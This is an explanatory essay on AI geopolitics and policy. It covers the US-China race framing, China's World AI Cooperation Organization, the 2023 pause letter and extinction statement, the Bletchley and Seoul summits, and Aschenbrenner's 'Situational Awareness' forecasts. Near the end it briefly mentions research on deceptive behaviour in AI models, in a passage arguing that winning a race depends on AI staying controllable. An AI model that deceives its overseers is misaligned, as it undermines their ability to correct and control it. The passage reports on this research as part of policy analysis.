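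If the description of an AI race is wrong, lobbying may explain its popularity, according to Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House on the 2025 AI plan, and gave the rivalry as a reason to relax copyright rules. Critics of the race metaphor wrote in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that campaigners for a moratorium on state AI laws used the same argument.

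Anthropic and Nvidia agree that there is an AI race, but each recommends a way to win it that suits its own interests. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the race required a trillion-dollar construction programme. A politician who accepts that there is a race still has to choose among these policies.

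Lobbying can explain why the belief in a race spread, but a self-interested claim may still be true. The best-known critiques also do not come from independent sources. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the research behind Transformer's article, and in 2025 he argued that a race for decisive strategic advantage is a "dangerous fiction". Transformer discloses that its main funder paid for work at CSET and RAND, two of the institutions it says influenced Biden's policy. The 2018 paper warned about the rhetoric of a race but accepted that strategies were changing.

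Chinese policy documents can't establish whether the government is seeking AGI, since a government that wanted it for military reasons might well leave it out of a public plan for industry. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said openly that they want to build AGI.

Another objection applies whatever Beijing intends. The critics in Lawfare argue that AI development, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly to whoever is behind. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* likewise argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. Anyone convinced that AGI would give its first owner a permanent lead will reject this, since for them AGI is the finish line. That disagreement is about what the technology can do, so a better reading of Chinese documents won't resolve it.

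### The rivalry that does exist

Chinese leaders do describe AI as a competition. The 2017 plan calls for China to "seize the strategic initiative" from other countries and devotes a section to moving AI between civilian and military use. CSET's translation of China's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021) quotes Xi Jinping calling faster AI development a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technology. The United States also treats China as a rival. It restricts chip sales and has threatened Chinese AI firms with sanctions.

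Chinese models are close enough to American ones to make the American lead look fragile. One analyst estimated that they were only months behind when Kimi K3 launched. The gap in particular skills can be much wider. For example, K3 scored less than half as well as the leading American models in the government test of browser attacks. American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones, putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres.

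A small gap is poor evidence of what the Chinese government wants, though, because Moonshot would have had reason to catch up with American firms anyway, to win customers. The evidence supports the idea of a contest over chips, models and military uses, with Chinese companies close behind. It gives much less support to the idea that the Chinese state is racing towards AGI.

An official can defend chip controls by arguing that China's army would use the chips, without taking a view on AGI. But the argument that safety rules must wait because every month counts holds only if a rival would use those months to gain a decisive advantage.

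Talk of a race may also make the rivalry worse. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its 2025 AI plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant there said the line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is plausible that officials in either country will find it harder to recommend caution once the other side has announced that it means to win.

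### China's alternative

On July 26, 2025, within days of the American plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a rival plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The 13-point plan calls AI an "international public good" and frames the problem as unequal access. It says that poorer countries need computing power, data and training, and that governments should remove barriers to technology. It also says that the United Nations should be the main channel for making rules, and that those rules should respect national sovereignty. On safety, it proposes regular risk assessments, stricter handling of riskier systems and shared arrangements for emergencies.

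This alternative framing serves Chinese interests about as well as the idea of a race serves American companies. Fewer barriers to technology would presumably mean fewer controls on chips, and respect for sovereignty protects Beijing from foreign criticism of how it uses AI at home. The proposals could still be useful to a country that has little computing power of its own.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body for AI cooperation, as Digital Watch reported in *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. For a year no country formally announced that it would join. Then, on July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African states, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Xi opened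 the city's annual AI conference the next day by warning against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times, in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, took as a rebuke to American policy. Eight more countries, among them Viet Nam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

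By August 12 China's foreign minister was putting the number of founding members at 38. None belonged to the G7 or the European Union. Anna Sytnik, a Russian policy expert, examined the founding agreement in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Each state has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, so it leaves out the military part of the rivalry. Sytnik points out that equal votes do not guarantee an equal part in preparing decisions. The headquarters will be in Shanghai, there is no permanent independent panel of technical experts, and the agreement does not cap any one donor's share of the budget.

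In August, Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica, the American alliance for securing the supply chains that AI depends on, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and then become a founding member of the Chinese organisation too, which suggests that it wanted what both sides offered and did not accept either side's description of the contest.

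China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Beijing has also invited the European Commission to join, the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo reported in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, although the EU already belongs to Pax Silica. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from CEIAS, a European research institute on Asia, calls China's bid to lead AI governance "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but advises Europe to watch which countries join after Serbia. On September 26, 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, one of the commission's lesser-known ideas.

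## The 2023 extinction-risk statement and the Bletchley summit

In November 2023, a year after the American chip controls, China and the United States both agreed to a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI at a summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park. A week earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had quoted in a speech a one-sentence statement about human extinction, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed in May. The statement proposed no action, unlike an open letter from March, which had made a specific proposal that no lab acted on.

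### The letter that asked for a pause

The March text was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival. It asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for a government moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that companies followed them. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) said that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on sale.

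More than 1,000 people signed at first. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three DeepMind researchers among them. The heads of the three leading labs did not sign.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. According to Business Insider, he agreed with parts of the letter and said OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between training and release. If these statements were accurate, a pause would have affected OpenAI little and would have fallen mainly on the firms trying to overtake it. Those firms had no reason to stop unless everyone did, and nobody could verify that everyone had. No government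 threatened a moratorium. Musk himself launched a new AI company, xAI, that summer.

### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on May 30. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed by that day. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. Bill Gates, a US congressman and several professors at Chinese institutions also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

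The 2023 statement places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, dangers for which governments already have agencies, treaties and budgets. The comparison gives officials a rough idea of how seriously to take AI, whereas the word "extinction" alone might have sounded like science fiction. The statement gives no probability or date, so people who put the risk at one percent and people who put it at fifty percent can both sign it.

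The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) develops both analogies. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, noted in it that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries had managed to cooperate to prevent nuclear war. The comparison leaves out that several of the signatories were competing to build the technology they were warning about, whereas companies don't compete to produce pandemics.

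The sentence performs the first of Entman's four functions of a frame, defining a problem, and perhaps a little of the third, moral judgment, since it implies that governments ought to care more. It gives no cause, blames nobody and suggests no remedy. The March letter did all three. It blamed an "out-of-control race" between labs, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and called for a pause. A lab chief who signed it would have been condemning his own conduct and promising to change it.

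Hendrycks deliberately left policies out of the statement. He told Roose that a list of 30 interventions would have diluted the message, and that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports him saying that longer statements also give people small details to object to. Nitze had left the cost out of NSC-68 for much the same reason, though he had a figure in mind. Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would prompt others to think about policies.

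### What Sunak did with it

Sunak reposted the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. This was a new emphasis. His government's March white paper on AI regulation had treated existential risk as improbable and mentioned it only briefly.

On June 7 he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the experts' warning from the previous week, including the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Hassabis and Amodei provided supporting quotations.

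The government also began to present money it had already committed as funding for AI safety. In April it had given £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, mentioned safety, but said the money would go into infrastructure and public procurement, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and spread the technology. When the investor Ian Hogarth became chair in June, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research". By September its partners included the Center for AI Safety. In October Sunak presented the £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided.

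Sunak was less definite about extinction itself. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported that when he was asked at London Tech Week in June whether he believed in an existential risk, he talked about jobs and misuse, and then about risks that "some would call existential". On October 26, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the May statement in full, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said leaders still had to act because so many of the biggest developers were giving the warning themselves.

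He proposed a remedy, which the sentence had not done. Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute to test new models, since only their developers then tested them. He would also propose an international panel of experts, inspired by the one on climate change. But he would not "rush to regulate", because he thought it impossible to write sensible laws for something the government did not yet understand.

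### The Bletchley Declaration

Before the summit, Sunak pressed other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). He largely succeeded. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration doesn't use the words "extinction" or "existential". It comes closest to the fear behind the May statement when it mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

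Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, among them China, India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Nigeria. Sunak had defended inviting China, arguing that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power. With so many governments involved, the text could not be very demanding. It recommends a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, accepts that national policies may differ, and commits the participants mainly to research, cooperation and further meetings. It also covers bias, privacy and help for developing countries, the last of which became a main theme of China's own governance plan in 2025. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the summit a major diplomatic breakthrough. That seems fair given the range of countries that agreed, but less so given how little they committed to do.

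The United States announced its own AI safety institute at the summit, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Sunak announced that labs would give governments early access to their models, although Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found the announcement light on detail. Britain has since received such access in at least one important case. CEPA reports that when Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, Britain's institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, was the only non-American body allowed to evaluate it.

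### Sixteen companies at Seoul

On May 21, 2024, as a second summit opened in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted a set of voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, whose definition of frontier AI follows Bletchley's closely. Each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
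- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable", and explain how it chose them;
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

The last of these is a conditional pause. It resembles the pause the March letter had demanded, except that each company would set its own threshold and decide whether a model had crossed it. The text contains no penalty. Meta, Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu all signed on those terms, although Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

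Governments moved more slowly. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* reports that 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons. China did not sign the separate leaders' declaration, according to Freshfields' list of signatories.

### The objections

The computational linguist Emily Bender responded to the May statement that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The March letter had cited her paper on the dangers of language models in its first footnote, so the two camps agreed on some of the evidence but disagreed about what politicians should spend their time on.

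O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that governments can in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but in practice their attention is scarce and they have to choose. He pointed out that the White House's voluntary agreement with AI companies that summer covered only models more powerful than any then available, and that Altman had likewise proposed licences for future systems in the Senate while avoiding hard questions about his current products. O'Shaughnessy also doubted that superintelligence was close, partly because data and computing power might become too expensive. AI has since advanced much further than those doubts suggested, but his point about attention does not depend on them.

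Hendrycks answered such objections by saying that regulators could manage "urgent, ongoing harms" as well. Hassabis said nobody should wait until the eve of AGI to discuss its risks, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner who signed the statement, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with this danger in time.

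Events in 2023 partly support both sides. Two days before the summit, President Biden issued an executive order covering bias and job losses as well as national security, and the EU was finishing a broad AI law. Later survey experiments found little sign that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. The objection has more force in Britain, where Sunak gave the gravest warning but chose the lightest regulation. Dragos Tudorache, who led work on the EU law in the European Parliament, said it made no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it".

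Critics also suspected the companies' motives, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked the day the statement came out whether it was a marketing ploy. Meyer thought its vagueness suited the lab chiefs, since it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. A more concrete worry was licensing, which Altman supported. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few large companies would be able to comply. The labs were divided, though, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". But many of the statement's signatories were professors with no lab to protect. The chief executives gave up nothing by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they were sincere.

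*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 investigation by Politico, looked instead at funding. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022. It had also set aside nearly $3 million for a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. One fellow went straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing AI licences. Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of CSET, the research centre whose alumni worked on the chip controls. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board.

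Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the organisation's funders or grantees. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies but not smaller ones, which is roughly the reverse of Raji's prediction. Moskovitz said any returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. The fellowship's director said it did not select for belief in long-term risks, although Politico found a 2022 document welcoming candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophes. The grants help explain why an organisation with staff and contacts was ready when politicians became interested, but they do little to explain why Hinton or Bengio signed the statement.

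### What ChatGPT would have caused anyway

Much of the political attention to AI came before the May statement, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Britain had already funded its taskforce, and the G7 had discussed AI in Japan. On May 24 Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three men's signatures on the statement became public six days later, so the statement cannot have introduced Sunak to the subject. Hassabis also briefed him personally that year on whether AI posed an existential threat (New Statesman, 2026).

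The March letter may also have played a part. Tudorache said that Sunak began seriously sounding the alarm only after it appeared, and that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" until then. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, though the institute is not a neutral judge.

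Britain had its own reasons for choosing this topic for a summit. Its technology envoy in Washington, Joe White, said that Sunak focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating the work of the G7, which was writing a code of conduct for AI companies. Sunak also wanted AI firms to invest in Britain, and a summit that offered them testing without regulation did not discourage them. Officials had probably started planning the summit before May 30, since eight days is very little time to conceive a meeting of world leaders and win American support for it.

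American policy offers a rough comparison. Biden had also met the heads of the AI labs in May 2023, and the same chatbots and the same 22-word statement were available to him, but his executive order concentrated on more immediate problems. The statement therefore did not determine policy even in governments that took AI seriously. Without it, ChatGPT would probably still have led to the taskforce, the G7 code and the American order, and perhaps to a British summit of some kind. It is less likely that the summit would have been about catastrophe, or that governments would have taken on testing for extreme risks so soon.

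The lab chiefs could have pushed Sunak in that direction privately, but that would not have given him a reason he could cite in public. In October he had to explain to voters why a remote danger justified creating a new institute and inviting China to the summit. He quoted the extinction-risk statement and pointed to its signatories.

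## "Situational Awareness" and the call for an AI Manhattan Project

The 2023 extinction statement had hundreds of signatories but proposed no remedy. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher in his early twenties, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that the American government would end up building superintelligence itself. The essay had no official standing. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he said this was for asking outside experts about a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He launched an investment fund alongside the essay, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

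Within weeks of the essay's publication, Axios summarised it in ten takeaways in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), warning that it relied on a lot of speculation but calling it a useful synthesis of what Silicon Valley insiders were saying. Aschenbrenner similarly said he had drawn on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Ivanka Trump later shared the essay online. In November a congressional commission called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

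### Five steps to a government project

The argument is a chain, and each step depends on the ones before it.

1. Effective compute, meaning raw computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year.
2. If that continues, AGI is "strikingly plausible" by 2027.
3. Hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could then do AI research. They would squeeze a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and superintelligence would soon follow.
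4. Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and China still has a chance of getting it first.
5. No start-up can handle such a technology, so by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government AGI project.

Someone who gives each of the first four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a 41 percent chance. A government might well prepare for that possibility, but it would be rash to stake everything on it.

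### The arithmetic

Aschenbrenner expected gains of half an order of magnitude a year from computing power and the same from algorithms. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The two gains multiply, which makes the combined gain about tenfold a year.

| Years after GPT-4 | Raw compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
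| 2 | 10 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 4 | 100 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the last row, four years after GPT-4, falls in 2027. GPT-2 and GPT-4 were also four years apart, and Aschenbrenner compared the change between them to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, starting from the high-school student.

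The date does not depend much on the exact rates. If each half grew by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, effective compute would reach 10,000 times GPT-4's level in late 2029. The comparison with schoolchildren is shakier. Nobody has a formula that converts a 10,000-fold increase in computing power into years of schooling, and a model can pass a graduate exam and still fail at something a child finds easy.

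Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means making better use of an existing model, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out a task. He left it out of the tenfold sum.

### What had grown by late 2026

The most direct check on the first step is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published on December 4. It discusses how to measure progress if labs want to slow it down. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

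OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates usually put it at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With growth of half an order of magnitude a year, a leading model in late 2026 would have needed about 10^27. Most of the year's Claude models therefore used less than a tenth of the compute that the essay's trend implies. If they still kept to the overall pace of tenfold a year, the combined gains from everything except raw compute must have been about sixfold a year, roughly double Aschenbrenner's figure for algorithms. This is a rough calculation that compares models from two companies. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, also pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

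Kaplan similarly concluded that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and further training. Aschenbrenner was right to expect a building boom, but much of the new capacity goes to research on how to train models, and less to single enormous training runs.

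The two halves of his sum, computing power and algorithms, are also not fully independent. Some algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, so a lab with less computing power would never have gained much from them.

"Unhobbling", the part without a number, mattered most for a while. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well the company's models predict text before any later training. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from what it did with its models after this initial training, above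 all from teaching them to reason at length before answering. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities.

OpenAI's text prediction then improved steeply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power.

Whether AGI will arrive in 2027 depends partly on what counts as AGI. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long programming tasks take a human and checks which ones a model can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimated task lengths as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in three years, although the true figure for the newer model could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.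 More recent OpenAI models have resolved a series of open mathematical questions.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles ordinary, messy work much less well than test questions. Naam found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. Both sets of findings can be accurate, because office work is often harder to check than a proof. Even so, the forecast of AGI by 2027 looks far more reasonable now than it did to most people in 2024.

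### Twice as fast or ten times as fast

At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of algorithmic progress is five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. Fitting that into one year would require progress ten times as fast. For comparison, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The testers, who had unusual access to Anthropic's research, thought that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up.

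In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Tadepalli argues that once AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. OpenAI likewise attributes less than half of its own speed-up in 2026 to automation.

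A twofold speedup is far below a tenfold one, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Pachocki considers a sudden run of fundamental advances conceivable as soon as 2027. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The third step of the argument is still a forecast, though it looks more likely than it did in 2024.

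### Why a short lead might be decisive

The claim of a decisive advantage depends on the third step, because by most estimates Chinese developers are only months behind American ones. If research runs at ten times its old speed, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. At twice the old speed, it equals one year, which may bring a real military benefit but hardly a permanent one. Anyone who doubts the tenfold acceleration therefore has good reason to doubt the decisive advantage too.

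The Lawfare critics' objection that knowledge leaks to whoever is behind also applies here. Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs were practically handing the secrets of AGI to China's Communist Party, and he wanted to lock the labs down. Kaplan's figures make this disagreement more important, because if progress comes mainly from algorithms, a spy gains more by copying a few good ideas than by learning the layout of a data centre. That is a reason to take security seriously, but also to doubt that any lead would last.

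Even a decisive advantage would not mean that the government has to run the project. It could instead impose security rules on private labs, test their models or buy what they make, as it does with fighter jets. Winning would also gain a country nothing if it couldn't control the AI it had built. Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that the case for a takeover depends on AI remaining controllable, and that research on deceptive behaviour in AI models has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about this. *Situational Awareness* itself calls control an unsolved but solvable problem.

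Dubach also checked the essay's forecasts for specific dates and found them more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected the government to treat AI as a matter of national security and control it more tightly. Instead, the government loosened some export controls and made commercial deals. In late 2026, the leading models still come from private companies.

### The Commission's first recommendation

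On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to study relations between the two countries, and Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered* describes it as well respected in Washington. The report made 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as AI that matches or beats humans in every cognitive domain. The commission wanted the Pentagon to help give the project priority. It favoured partnerships with companies but gave no specific plan for investment.

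"Situational Awareness" contains the same main elements, including AGI as a prize, China as the rival and the atomic bomb programme as the model. By then, the essay had been circulating for five months in Silicon Valley and among people close to the incoming president. This suggests, but does not show, that the essay had an influence.

The shared vocabulary is weak evidence of the essay's influence, because Altman was reportedly already speaking of an "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017. The commission's job is to look for Chinese threats, so it did not need the essay to identify one. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, defended the recommendation by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power.

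The two texts also differ in their proposals. Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would recognise the stakes late and take charge in 2027 or 2028, and he devoted whole chapters to security and to controlling the systems. The commission recommended that Congress begin a race at once. A staff memo citing the essay, or an early draft without such a programme, would be much stronger evidence of a connection. Without such evidence, the most likely explanation is that both drew on the same conversations, and that the essay made an ambitious version of the idea respectable enough for the commission to list first.

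### Creating the threat it warns of

Critics worry that predictions like these are partly self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders read that the United States intends to reach superintelligence first and gain a decisive military advantage, they have a reason to start their own crash programme. Americans would then cite that programme as proof that the warning was right. The Obsolete Newsletter, a publication on AI and geopolitics, accused the commission of calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". There was indeed little sign in 2024 of a Chinese state project to build AGI.

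The same criticism applies to the options the essay presents. It says that "if we’re lucky, we’ll be in an all-out race with the CCP" and, if not, in an all-out war. Racing looks moderate next to war, much as rearmament did next to the other options in NSC-68. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal, but only once it is clear that America will win. Nitze's group likewise refused to negotiate from a weak position.

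This kind of fear may also be hard to ease. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian recalls people in Washington telling her they would accept slower AI development if the United States were further ahead of China. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

These critics can't blame Aschenbrenner for the rivalry itself. The US government had restricted China's access to chips in 2022, and Chinese officials can see American data centres being built regardless of what anyone writes. A warning can also be both provocative and correct. If a lead of a few months would be decisive, keeping quiet about it would leave one country unprepared and do little to stop the other. The criticism is stronger against the commission, because foreign governments can dismiss a former employee's essay much more easily than advice from a body that Congress created.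 Foreign governments might also respond to a crash programme by sabotaging it, a possibility that *Superintelligence Strategy* discussed the following year.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known rival to this view. By "normal", they mean that people will adopt AI gradually and can keep control of it, as they have with other powerful tools. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

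Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. In risky fields such as medicine, adoption is slow for good reason. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

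The two authors therefore want governments to build resilience, for instance through better cyber defences, and to help institutions learn to use AI well. They oppose trying to restrict powerful AI to a few hands because that concentrates power and leaves society more fragile if the restrictions fail. A secret government project would be close to the opposite of what they recommend.

*AI as Normal Technology* has so far held up better on adoption than on technical progress. Naam's figures on office work are consistent with useful applications lagging well behind impressive test results. But models have improved faster than a reader of the paper would probably have expected, and its historical examples don't quite answer Aschenbrenner's third step. An intelligence explosion requires a few AI companies to automate their own research, not hospitals and factories to adopt AI, and those companies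 are unusually willing to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that even a superintelligent system has to act in a world of slow institutions and physical experiments before it can give anyone power. The two sides disagree mainly about how much military advantage could come directly from a laboratory.

### The author's fund

Aschenbrenner's investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, began in 2024 with about $225 million, according to Protos' *Leopold Aschenbrenner is back to losing money in AI stocks* (2026). It borrowed money to buy shares in companies that supply the AI building boom, and did extremely well for two years. The fund reported a 439 percent return for the first half of 2026 and peaked at $45 billion in assets, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

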